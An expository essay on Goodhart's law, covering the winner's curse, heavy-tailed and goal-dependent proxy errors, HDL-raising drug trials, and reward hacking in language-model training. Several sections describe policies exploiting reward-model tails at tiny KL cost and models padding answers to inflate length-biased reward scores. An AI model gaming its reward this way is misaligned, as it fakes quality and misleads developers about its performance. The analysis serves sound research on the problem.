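Auctions are the clearest case. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, but the winning bid will probably be above it. Economists call this the winner's curse. The bidders all compete for the same jar, so the winner has no regret from missing a better one, but still loses money by overestimating the value of the coins. Contractors face the same problem in reverse, since the lowest bidder is likely to have underestimated its costs.

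The tutoring school could lose in a similar way. Suppose that introducing a programme in every class costs as much as the school would pay for a gain of 10 exam points. Programme B's trial showed a gain of 13 points, so the school introduces it, gets 7, and is worse off by the equivalent of 3 points than if it had done nothing. The true effects of the four programmes have a variance of 8.5 and the trial errors a variance of 12.5, so k is about 0.4. Shrinking B's result toward the average of 6 gives a forecast of about 8.8 points. That is still higher than B's true effect, but it is below 10, so the school would not introduce the programme.

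Technology companies face this problem when they test product changes. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe how experiments selected for launch at Meta and elsewhere tend to have inflated effect estimates, which make projections of their impact too optimistic. Their method shrinks each experiment's estimate by an amount that depends on the experiment's characteristics. Berman and colleagues note that finding the best treatment isn't enough for a firm that has to justify the cost of deploying it. The errors also accumulate when a firm adds up the gains from many winners. *SAGE* reports a total gain of 29.4% from a chain of accepted changes but warns that this figure is too high, because each change was accepted partly on the strength of a lucky measurement.

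The size of such losses depends mostly on how much people commit. If thirty bidders make unbiased estimates of the jar's value with a standard deviation of $5, and each bids their estimate, the winner overpays by about $10. With a thousand bidders, the winner would overpay by only about $16. Overpaying by the same number of standard deviations would be ruinous in an auction for an oil field.

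## When noise alone cancels the gain: heavy tails and dependent errors

Normally distributed noise does little harm because very large errors almost never occur. When such errors are more common, selecting harder on the proxy can erase all the benefit it first brought, even if the error is independent of the goal.

### A rare scoring glitch

Suppose each candidate's goal value V is drawn from a standard normal distribution. A program scores V exactly, except that it adds 100 points to one candidate in 1,000 at random. Best-of-n picks the best candidate if no candidate in the pool gets the extra points. If one does, best-of-n picks that candidate, whose V is zero on average.

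| Candidates | Chance of at least one glitch | Goal value obtained | Goal value with exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 2.5 | 4.4 |

The goal value recovers because a pool of 10,000 contains about ten glitches. All ten have the same 100 extra points, so the one with the highest V wins. In a very large pool, best-of-n does about as well as an exact score would with a thousandth of the candidates. The goal value returns to its early peak of 2.3 only when the pool reaches roughly 55,000. The curve therefore turns twice, unlike the single-peaked curves in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

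Garrabrant's advice to take the highest score fails here, because a candidate that scores 3 is worth 3, while one that scores 100 is worth about 0. Selection still never does harm on average, since the glitch is independent of V.

Reward models are usually rated by how often they rank two randomly drawn candidates correctly. That measure would miss this problem, because the program would be right 99.9% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such averages mostly describe candidates that best-of-n never picks. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

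### Heavy and light tails

The recovery in this example required every glitch to be the same size. When errors vary in size, the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition, on which an error X has a heavy tail if, for every positive a, e^(ax)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, where P(X > x) is the chance that the error exceeds x. This means that the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws, the log-normal distribution and Student's t-distribution have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

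Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors differ enormously in how quickly large values become rare. If P(X > x) = 1/x³, an error above 20 is one-eighth as common as an error above 10. For an exponential error with mean 1, a value above 20 is about 22,000 times rarer than a value above 10, and for a standard normal error it is about 10^65 times rarer.

The tail of the error distribution affects the gap between the largest error in a pool and the second largest. With normal errors, the gap shrinks as the pool grows, so the top candidates have nearly equal errors and differences in V determine which one ranks first. With exponential errors, the average gap stays the same, and with power-law errors it keeps growing. If the glitches in the example followed a power law instead of always being 100, the largest would eventually exceed the next by so much that differences in V no longer mattered.

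Gui and colleagues prove that, for a goal with a limited range and an independent error, the outcome of best-of-n depends on the error's tail. With normal errors, the average goal value approaches the top of the range. With errors that have an exponential tail on both sides, it levels off short of the top, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to the average of a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already worked out the exponential and power-law cases for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Light-tailed errors, such as exponential ones, can still limit the gain. If V is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, the average goal value levels off at 1 however hard one selects.

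In the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise, as a rule of thumb, against selecting more strictly than the top 14%, even if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. They also show that when the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy works better and better at the top, because an extreme score usually comes from an extreme value of the goal.

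How large the pool must be before a heavy-tailed error lowers the goal value depends on the shape of the tail. Student's t-distribution approaches the normal distribution as its degrees of freedom increase. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 candidates, the goal value rose and then fell when the error had six or fewer degrees of freedom, but rose throughout when it had 30. An error with 30 degrees of freedom is still heavy-tailed by the definition, but the decline would come only in much larger pools.

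### Why the gain disappears

Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for selection by a threshold, where one accepts only options with U of at least t. They first show that, as t rises, the average goal value returns to its level before selection if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal. Specifically, the error must be subexponential, which is a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, and the ratio t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) must go to zero for some p above 1.

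When the sum of two subexponential quantities is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. If two strangers have a combined fortune of two billion dollars, for example, one of them probably has almost all of it, whereas two strangers with a combined height of 13 feet 6 inches are probably both very tall.

The proof divides the accepted options by their V. Most have an ordinary V and a huge error, and among these, selection hardly affects V. Suppose P(X > x) = 1/x³ and the threshold t is 1,000. An option with V = 0 needs an error above 1,000, while one with V = 2 needs an error above 998, which makes it only 0.6% more likely to pass. Three other groups could change the average, but all become negligible as t rises. A very negative V is rare and needs an even larger error. A fairly large V together with a fairly large error is less likely than a single huge error. A V near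 t is much rarer than an error near t, because V has the thinner tail.

The second result covers errors for which P(X > t + 1) shrinks toward zero relative to P(X > t) as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential errors don't. If V has no upper limit, its average among the accepted options then grows without limit as the threshold rises. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 10, an option with V = 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as one with V = 0, so selecting on U also selects very strongly on V.

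### A large reward at almost no KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, developers usually maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. They hope this penalty will keep the model close to outputs where the reward model is accurate.

For light-tailed, independent errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the goal V without limit if V has no upper bound. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since U = V + X, this factor equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, only e^(V/β) affects the new distribution of V, however large the errors are. If V is standard normal, its new average is 1/β, so halving β doubles it. The argument requires the average of e^(X/β) to be finite, which is true of normal errors at every β but not of exponential errors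 once β is small.

If the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence. To construct one, choose a high reward t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This increases the average reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero. The next table gives the KL divergence, in nats, needed to raise the average reward by at least about 10.

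| Reward level t | Share of answers above t | Power law, P(U > t) = 1/t³ | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 | 5,000,000 |

A model that gives an answer that scores a million points once in 100,000 tries barely differs from its reference policy by this measure. The construction works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model that chooses one token at a time can produce any distribution over texts.

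Kwa and colleagues show that such a policy can shift the average of a light-tailed goal V only slightly when the KL divergence is small. For a standard normal V, the shift is at most √(2·KL), or about 0.02 in the bottom row of the table. The bound holds even if the error and the goal are dependent. It applies in both directions, so the average of V can't fall by more than about 0.02 either.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, and the goal may grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence fixed. Once the reward is very large, the easiest way to raise it further without raising the KL divergence may be to make the rare exploits more extreme and let the quality of ordinary answers fall.

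Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect of the tail alone by raising the reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power with its sign preserved. This stretches the top of the scale but keeps every answer in the same order. When they trained a small language model on this reward with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for the goal, rose at first and then collapsed. Replacing the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily, largely prevented the collapse.

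Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out the construction in the table. Kwa and colleagues warn that this introduces a new error when the goal has a heavy tail. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to limit a loss once it passes the cap. Rescaling doesn't help best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. If we squeezed the glitch program's scores into the range from 0 to 1, the candidates with the glitch would still come first.

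### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) with two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous because of an outlier. They then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, which are closer to the text reward models are trained on. These scores also looked roughly normal.

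Random samples contain few extreme cases, so the researchers also used an automated search for inputs that Starling scores highly. The best input it found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the chat model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-n would need about 1.7 million candidates to get that far from the chat model.

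This is decent evidence that the easy exploits in the theorem weren't available in these two models. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because both models are old and small and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. The experiments also measured the reward U, whereas the theorems on selection concern the error X. A light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error, but the error and the true value could both have heavy tails that cancel out. In a strict sense no such reward can have a heavy tail, since limited text length means finitely many outputs and therefore a highest score, so the relevant property is how the scores behave over the range that optimization reaches.

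More recently, Zhang and colleagues also described common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model to search for inputs that a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model overrates, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than normal, so a tail measured before optimization may not be the one that matters later. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail separately for each of 500 prompts and found large differences between them, although it defines a heavy tail as many answers scoring close to the maximum.

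Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index of toxicity scores. This index is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 also falsely appeared to have very heavy tails until Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale.

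Gui and colleagues used questions with checkable answers, so they could test directly whether the highest-scoring answers were correct and did not have to measure reward in place of error. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, failures among the top scores were rare and all occurred in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each maths problem, no reward model given both the question and the answer showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy. One given only the answers was most accurate with four candidates and six percentage points less accurate with 256.

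These results imply that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, more optimization should never reduce how well the goal is met, yet Gao and colleagues found that it did. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. For example, the same features that lead a reward model to score an answer too highly may also make the answer worse.

### When the error depends on the goal

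A proxy can do harm when bad options have larger errors, and stricter selection can make the harm worse. Suppose half the candidates are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = −1. The error has a standard deviation of 1 for the good candidates and 2 for the bad ones. About 76% of candidates that score at least 1 are good, but this falls to half for those that score at least 3 and only 2% for those that score at least 5. The average V is zero for a random pick and close to −1 for candidates that score at least 5.

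A bad candidate starts two points behind a good one, but each standard deviation of luck adds twice as many points to its score. At high enough scores, this larger spread always outweighs the two-point gap. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normal and its spread depends on the goal value, then as n grows, best-of-n selects candidates with the goal value where the spread is widest. If that value is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than a random pick. In one of their simulations with this kind of failure, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

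Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a rough estimate of when the trouble starts. They assume that the scores of correct and incorrect answers are normal, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. If the correct answers have the higher mean and the incorrect ones the wider spread, the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about

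n = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

With the numbers above, this happens at about seven candidates. If the means were four points apart instead of two, it would happen at about 3,000. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore postpone the failure well beyond any pool developers test, without removing it.

A smaller error isn't always safer either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 for options whose V lies between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. If every option had the normal error, a score of 20 would mean an expected V of 4. Without that error, the best options can score 20 only if their V is 20, which is far rarer than a middle option with a large enough error. Nearly all the options that score 20 therefore come from the middle group, and their average V is about three-quarters. Kwa and colleagues say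 this average approaches zero as the score rises, but it should approach 1, because options at the upper edge of the middle group need the least error to reach a high score. In either case, making the proxy more accurate for the best options limits a gain that would otherwise keep growing with the score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence more generally and sort the outcomes by what happens as the proxy threshold rises toward its limit.

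| Case | What happens to the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays correlated with it among the top scores | The goal has a heavier tail than an independent error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, but the correlation among the top scores goes to zero | Goal and error are both normal |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | An independent error is exponential or has a heavier tail than the goal |
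| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Bad options have the heaviest errors |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" differently, to mean a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores. Their independent power-law error is strong in that sense, but the error counts as weak in the table because the goal falls only to its original average. The newer definition of "strong" matches harm much better. Both classifications can leave out what happens before the limit. The glitch example counts as no Goodhart in the table because the goal eventually grows without bound, but someone who stopped at 3,000 candidates would have lost most of the early gain.

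When the goal V and the error are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence doesn't change the benign outcome, provided the goal varies more than the error. Without that condition, under their formula, the goal can fall as the proxy rises, which happens when the covariance of goal and error is below −Var(V). This is less dangerous than dependence that ordinary cases don't reveal, because the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated from the start, and anyone who checked a few ordinary cases would reject the proxy.

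In their example of the strong case, the goal is never negative and averages 1. The error tends to be larger when the goal is closer to zero, and its overall distribution follows a power law. In one version, accepting only options with a proxy value above 20 reduces the average goal value to about 0.0025. In this model, the goal falls even faster when the error's overall tail is lighter, so we can't predict how bad the outcome will be from the heaviness of the tail alone.

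El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case where the goal has no lowest value. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. Only the shape of its tail differs, and the tail is heaviest for the worst options. As the threshold rises, the average goal value falls toward minus infinity.

### Are these cases still regressional?

Heavy-tailed, independent error is still regressional, because optimization does not change the relation between proxy and goal. Regressional failure can therefore cancel the entire gain.

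Dependent error is harder to classify. Every proxy equals the goal plus some error, so if that error can depend on the goal in any way, every proxy failure is regressional and the term becomes uninformative. It is better to reserve the term for errors that are independent of the goal. The claim that regressional failure does no harm holds only for such errors.

Many of the remaining cases will look like extremal Goodhart to the people involved, because the proxy worked well on everything they had checked. Even the glitch can look that way. Someone who checks 100 scores by hand has a 90% chance of finding no error and would probably trust the program. Someone who checks a million would find about 1,000 glitches and learn to ignore any score above 50, but could still miss a glitch that affects one candidate in a billion. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of candidates can rule out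 a decline in a larger one.

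## Acting on a correlate: wasted effort or harm

In the noise cases above, people chose among options without changing them. Causal Goodhart begins when someone changes an option to raise its proxy value. High air pressure raises a barometer's reading and usually brings fine weather, so a sailor can use a barometer to choose a day for a trip. But moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

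### One cause with two effects

Suppose a common cause C, here the air pressure, drives both the proxy U and the goal V:

U = C + a

V = C + b

C, a and b are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between U and V is then 0.5, and an option with an observed proxy value of u has an expected goal value of u/2.

Now suppose someone takes an option at random and sets its proxy to u by hand. Researchers who study causation write this as do(U = u), to distinguish it from merely observing that U equals u. The intervention replaces the equation for U and leaves the equation for V alone, so

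E[V | do(U = u)] = E[C] + E[b] = 0,

whatever u is. As in the earlier best-of-n example, picking the highest of 100 proxy values gives an average score of 3.55 and a goal value of 1.77. Setting a random option's proxy to 3.55 by hand gains nothing. Setting it to 1,000 gains nothing either, so the overestimate can grow without limit while the harm stays at zero.

Many correlations are partly causal. If we add 0.2·U to the equation for V, the expected goal value is 0.7 higher for each extra unit of U we observe, but rises by only 0.2 for each unit we add ourselves. The intervention does some good, but less than a third of what we would predict from the correlation.

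Garrabrant's test rules out causal Goodhart when one selects instead of intervening. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of choosing an algorithm by its results on test inputs. Causal Goodhart can't occur there because the choice doesn't change how well the algorithm performs.

The test works only if one selects from the population in which the correlation held. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the proxy and the goal are uncorrelated among options that share the same C. Ten boats in one harbour have the same air pressure, so their barometers differ only by instrument error, and picking the boat with the highest reading does not help. Selection fails here even though nobody has altered a barometer. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this case to extremal Goodhart because conditions differ from those in which people observed the correlation.

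### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal Goodhart by where the intervention takes place. Their examples come from schools.

In a shared-cause intervention, someone acts on C itself. Suppose pupils take two tests, and the scores correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. A teacher who trains this skill raises both scores. In the equations above, adding one unit to C adds one unit to both U and V, so the intervention works. But if the training brings every pupil to the same level of skill, the correlation between the tests falls from 0.5 to zero, and the first test no longer predicts the second. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a Goodhart effect because they define the term by the collapse of the relationship, but they accept that the overall result may be no worse than without the intervention. The loss comes later, if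 the school keeps using the first test to choose pupils.

In an intermediary intervention, someone acts on a link between the goal and the proxy. For example, a pupil's knowledge affects their exam answers, which determine their mark. A teacher who gives hints during the exam improves the answers and therefore the mark, but not the pupil's knowledge.

Metric manipulation means changing the proxy directly, as when the teacher alters the marks. If the teacher does this for personal gain and against the school's wishes, the case is adversarial.

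Understanding the causes doesn't always prevent a correlation from collapsing. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds many in one area, they slow the wind, and the old measurements no longer apply.

### The cost of a useless intervention

Suppose an intervention raises the proxy and has no effect on the goal, apart from the effort it takes. Let e be the cost of that effort, measured in units of the goal, and let G be the net gain from the best alternative use of the same resources. If the goal value was V₀ beforehand, the useless intervention leaves V₀ − e, while the best alternative would have given V₀ + G. Therefore

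harm = e

regret = e + G.

Neither the spending, e, nor the forgone gain, G, depends on how far the proxy rises. If a school spends its tutoring budget on exam hints instead of a programme that would have raised learning by 10 points, it forgoes those 10 points whether its marks rise by 5 or by 50. The budget limits both quantities, because e can't exceed what the school has to spend, and G can't exceed the most that the same money could achieve.

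The loss stays within this limit only if the school keeps to its budget. Marks improve after every round of spending, so the school may decide to spend more. A useless intervention can therefore continue much longer if its measure of success is misleading than if it visibly fails.

### How acting on a correlate does harm

An intervention on the proxy does harm if it also lowers the goal. Suppose each unit added to the proxy U lowers the goal V by s. The harm is then s times the increase in U. It starts with the first unit and grows as long as the intervention continues, limited only by the lowest value V can take. The original correlation between U and V contains no information about s, because it describes cases in which nobody intervened.

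An intervention also does harm when it takes resources that the goal already depends on. A school that buys exam hints with spare money wastes only the money, but if it replaces reading lessons with practice in exam technique, its pupils also miss what they would have learned in those lessons. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the person who pursued happiness alone gave up beauty in the same way. The loss is at most everything those resources supported, which may be little for a luxury but could be total if the resources are food or a hospital's staff.

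Finally, the intervention can destroy the proxy's information. With the proxy intact, picking the best of 100 options by U gained 1.77 units of V. If someone sets U to the same value for every option, selecting by U gains nothing. People who know that the proxy no longer works lose only that gain. The loss is greater if they still trust it, since a sailor whose barometer always reads fair may be worse off than one without a barometer. *Goodhart Taxonomy* mentions a person who avoids doctors because people who hear no bad news about their health are usually healthy. Garrabrant isn't sure that people who avoid doctors reason this way. Staying away doesn't make those who do ill, but they may miss a treatment that would have saved them.

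### HDL cholesterol

Medical researchers have tested a causal assumption of this kind in very large trials. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry cholesterol in the blood, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) reports 38% lower odds of a heart attack for each standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol. If HDL itself protects the heart, a drug that raises it should prevent heart attacks.

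Several companies developed drugs to raise HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL into other particles, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL), the "bad" cholesterol. The idea came from Japanese families whose CETP mutations gave them unusually high HDL, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021). The review collects the results of four large trials, though it has authors at NewAmsterdam Pharma, which has been developing its own CETP inhibitor.

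| Drug and trial | Patients | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Rate of main outcome relative to control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (ILLUMINATE, 2007) | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib (dal-OUTCOMES, 2012) | 15,871 | +31% to 40% | negligible | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib (ACCELERATE) | 12,092 | +95% | −22% | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib (REVEAL, 2017) | 30,449 | +138% | −23% | 0.91 |

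The main outcome in each trial combined several kinds of serious heart trouble, and in most trials it also included strokes. The cholesterol figures for evacetrapib and anacetrapib come from earlier, smaller trials.

Dalcetrapib is the clearest test of whether raising HDL helps, because it changed little else. The patients had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency, and half of them took the drug for a median of 31 months. HDL also rose by 4% to 11% in the placebo group, so the drug's own effect was somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The organisers stopped the trial early because it had almost no chance of showing a benefit. The confidence interval for the relative rate ran from 0.93 to 1.16, which is consistent with a small benefit or a modest harm. Patients whose HDL rose more did no better than the others. This looks like the default outcome of causal Goodhart, since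 years of work and thousands of patients' time did not improve the goal.

Torcetrapib did harm. In the ILLUMINATE trial, all patients took atorvastatin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. The organisers stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days, because the death rate was 58% higher among patients on torcetrapib. There were 49 cardiovascular deaths with torcetrapib and 35 without it, and 40 deaths from other causes against 20. Cardiovascular events increased by 25%, even though torcetrapib also lowered LDL by about 0.57 mmol/L. By the rule of thumb that Nurmohamed and colleagues use, that reduction should eventually prevent about 13% of cardiovascular events, so the drug's harmful effects were probably larger than the 25% increase suggests.

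The most likely explanation is a side effect unrelated to HDL or CETP. Torcetrapib raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and blood pressure, and systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mmHg. In laboratory studies, the drug made adrenal cells release more aldosterone and cortisol, and made artery walls produce more endothelin-1, which constricts blood vessels. The same side effects occurred in animals that have no CETP, so blocking CETP can't have caused them. Rader (2007), in a commentary on the trial, adds that aldosterone damages blood vessels directly by increasing inflammation and impairing their inner lining. Cardiovascular deaths were more common among patients with larger changes in their blood salts, as expected if aldosterone was responsible.

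Higher blood pressure alone doesn't explain the deaths among patients taking torcetrapib. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose systolic pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. The trial's investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. Later trials make that less likely. *Obicetrapib*, a 2023 review, traces torcetrapib's side effects to features of its chemical structure that none of the later CETP inhibitors shared. However, *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* found that anacetrapib and evacetrapib also raised blood pressure, but by less than torcetrapib.

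No study of HDL and heart attacks in the general population, however large, could have revealed this danger, because nobody in those studies was taking torcetrapib. The danger could be detected in trials of the drug, and short early trials had already shown a rise in blood pressure.

Anacetrapib did reduce major coronary events, but its large increase in HDL probably contributed little, because the reduction was about what one would expect from the drug's effect on LDL and similar particles. Evacetrapib also lowered LDL but did not reduce events, though Nurmohamed and colleagues argue that its trial, with a median of 26 months, was too short. In REVEAL, the anacetrapib trial, the drug and placebo groups took about three years to diverge.

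### What genes can show about HDL

Voight and colleagues used Mendelian randomisation to test whether HDL protects the heart. The method doesn't require giving anyone a drug. It relies on people inheriting gene variants more or less at random. If a variant raises HDL and affects nothing else, comparing carriers with non-carriers is similar to running a trial.

About 2.6% of the people studied carried a variant of the gene LIPG that raised HDL by 0.14 mmol/L. Carriers had about the same LDL, blood pressure and other risk factors as everyone else. If the correlation between HDL and heart attacks were causal, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack. Across 20 studies with 20,913 heart attack patients and 95,407 other people, their odds were only 1% lower, with a confidence interval from 12% lower to 11% higher.

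Voight and colleagues also combined 14 common variants that affect only HDL, and for comparison 13 that affect only LDL.

| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio in population studies | Odds ratio from gene variants |
|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

The LDL result shows that the method can detect a cause of heart attacks. The HDL result is less precise. It rules out a benefit as large as the population studies suggested, but not a moderate one. Six other variants that raise HDL were associated with fewer heart attacks, but all six also affected LDL or triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. A common cause that changes several blood fats would explain both these results and the original correlation.

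Some researchers still defend HDL. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet*, a 2022 review, calls the genetic findings inconsistent and notes that people with less active CETP have higher HDL and less heart disease. However, they also tend to have lower LDL. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* (2025) describes newer genetic studies in which larger HDL particles were associated with more cardiovascular disease and medium-sized ones with less. Total HDL may therefore combine helpful and harmful components, in which case the effect of raising it depends on the method. Voight and colleagues conclude only that some ways of raising HDL don't prevent heart attacks.

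Genetic support doesn't guarantee that an intervention will work either. Geneticists have long considered lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, a cause of cardiovascular disease. In Voight and colleagues' data, a variant that raises Lp(a) was associated with a 72% higher risk of heart attack. Yet the drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by 78% on average without improving cardiovascular outcomes, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). All 8,323 patients already had cardiovascular disease (Campbell, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, 2026). The genetic evidence may have been misleading, or treatment may have come too late, since people carry their genes from birth and these patients were already ill.

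### Answer length in reward models

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He thought most AI systems don't work in settings where it would matter, and the rest can easily avoid it. Most of his human examples sounded silly to him, like eating caviar to become rich. He recommends either selecting instead of intervening or checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it.

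Sensible people can make this mistake too. The researchers in the HDL trials had a strong correlation and a plausible biological mechanism. They followed Garrabrant's advice to check, but the check required tens of thousands of patients, some of whom died.

Reward models tend to favour long answers, which is a good candidate for the AI example that Garrabrant lacked. People tend to prefer thorough answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length. A language model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

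A small model shows why it matters how an answer becomes longer. Let T be the amount of useful content in an answer and P the amount of padding, both measured from their averages, so that length is L = T + P. Readers value content and mildly dislike padding, so the goal is V = T − 0.2·P. In answers from the reference policy, T and P are independent and normal, with variances of 1 and 0.25, which gives length a correlation of 0.85 with V. A reward model that predicts V as well as possible from length alone gives a score of 0.76·L.

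| Answer | Score | Expected goal value |
|---|---|---|
| Longest of 100 reference answers | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Average answer with padding added | 2.13 | −0.56 |

The two answers are equally long and have the same score. The first is long mostly because it has more content, so selecting it gives the value expected from its score. The second is padded and worse than an average answer, and more padding would raise its score while lowering its value further. By Garrabrant's test, this failure is causal Goodhart because it disappears when one selects among existing answers instead of padding them.

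Reinforcement learning does not necessarily lead a model to pad its answers. Under a KL penalty, the best policy changes the probability of all answers with the same score by the same factor, so their average quality stays the same, as it does under best-of-n. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' claim that causal failure looks regressional in their data. But training adjusts a network in small steps and may not reach the best policy. If the network learns to add padding more easily than it learns to add content, padded answers will become more common at every score.

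Real reward models also use the content, but they may still reward length. Suppose the reward model has a noisy measure of content, m, whose error has a variance of 0.25 and doesn't depend on padding. The best prediction of V is 0.33·L + 0.53·m, where length still has a positive weight because it helps correct the errors in m. More human comparisons of ordinary answers would not remove this weight, because the weight makes the predictions more accurate.

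Causal reward modelling is meant to make the score depend only on features that make an answer better. One way to do this is to pair each answer with a padded copy and train the reward model not to prefer the copy, which leaves a score of 0.8·m in this example. A cruder method is to subtract from the original score whatever part of it can be predicted from length. The next table compares the three scores.

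| Score based on | Effect of one unit of padding on the score | Goal value from best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Content and length | +0.33 | 2.31 |
| Content only | 0 | 2.24 |
| Content and length, minus everything length predicts | −0.43 | 0.90 |

Subtracting everything that length predicts removes the reward for padding, but it also removes most of the reward for thoroughness, because thorough answers are long. Training on padded copies avoids this and loses only about 3% of the gain from selection. But a developer who compared the scores only on ordinary answers would choose the one that rewards padding, because it predicts the goal slightly better.

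Padded copies help only if the people comparing them with the originals can recognise padding. If they prefer the padded copy because it looks more thorough, the reward model will learn the same preference. The measure of content can also have weaknesses, such as giving credit for points that repeat earlier ones in different words.

Garrabrant's optimism is still fairly reasonable for length. A padded copy of an answer is easy to make, and asking people which version they prefer is far easier and safer than running a drug trial. The same is true of any other feature that a developer suspects and can change without changing the rest of the answer. But a reward model can learn to reward many features that happen to accompany good answers, and developers can't test features that nobody has thought of.

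## Leaving the range where the proxy was tested

A proxy can fail even when it causes the goal. Sugar gives people energy. Garrabrant notes in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that humans evolved to like it when it was scarce and went along with good nutrition. People who can get as much as they want eat far too much and become less healthy. This is extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops tracking the goal outside the range where people observed the relation.

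### A model too simple, or a change of regime

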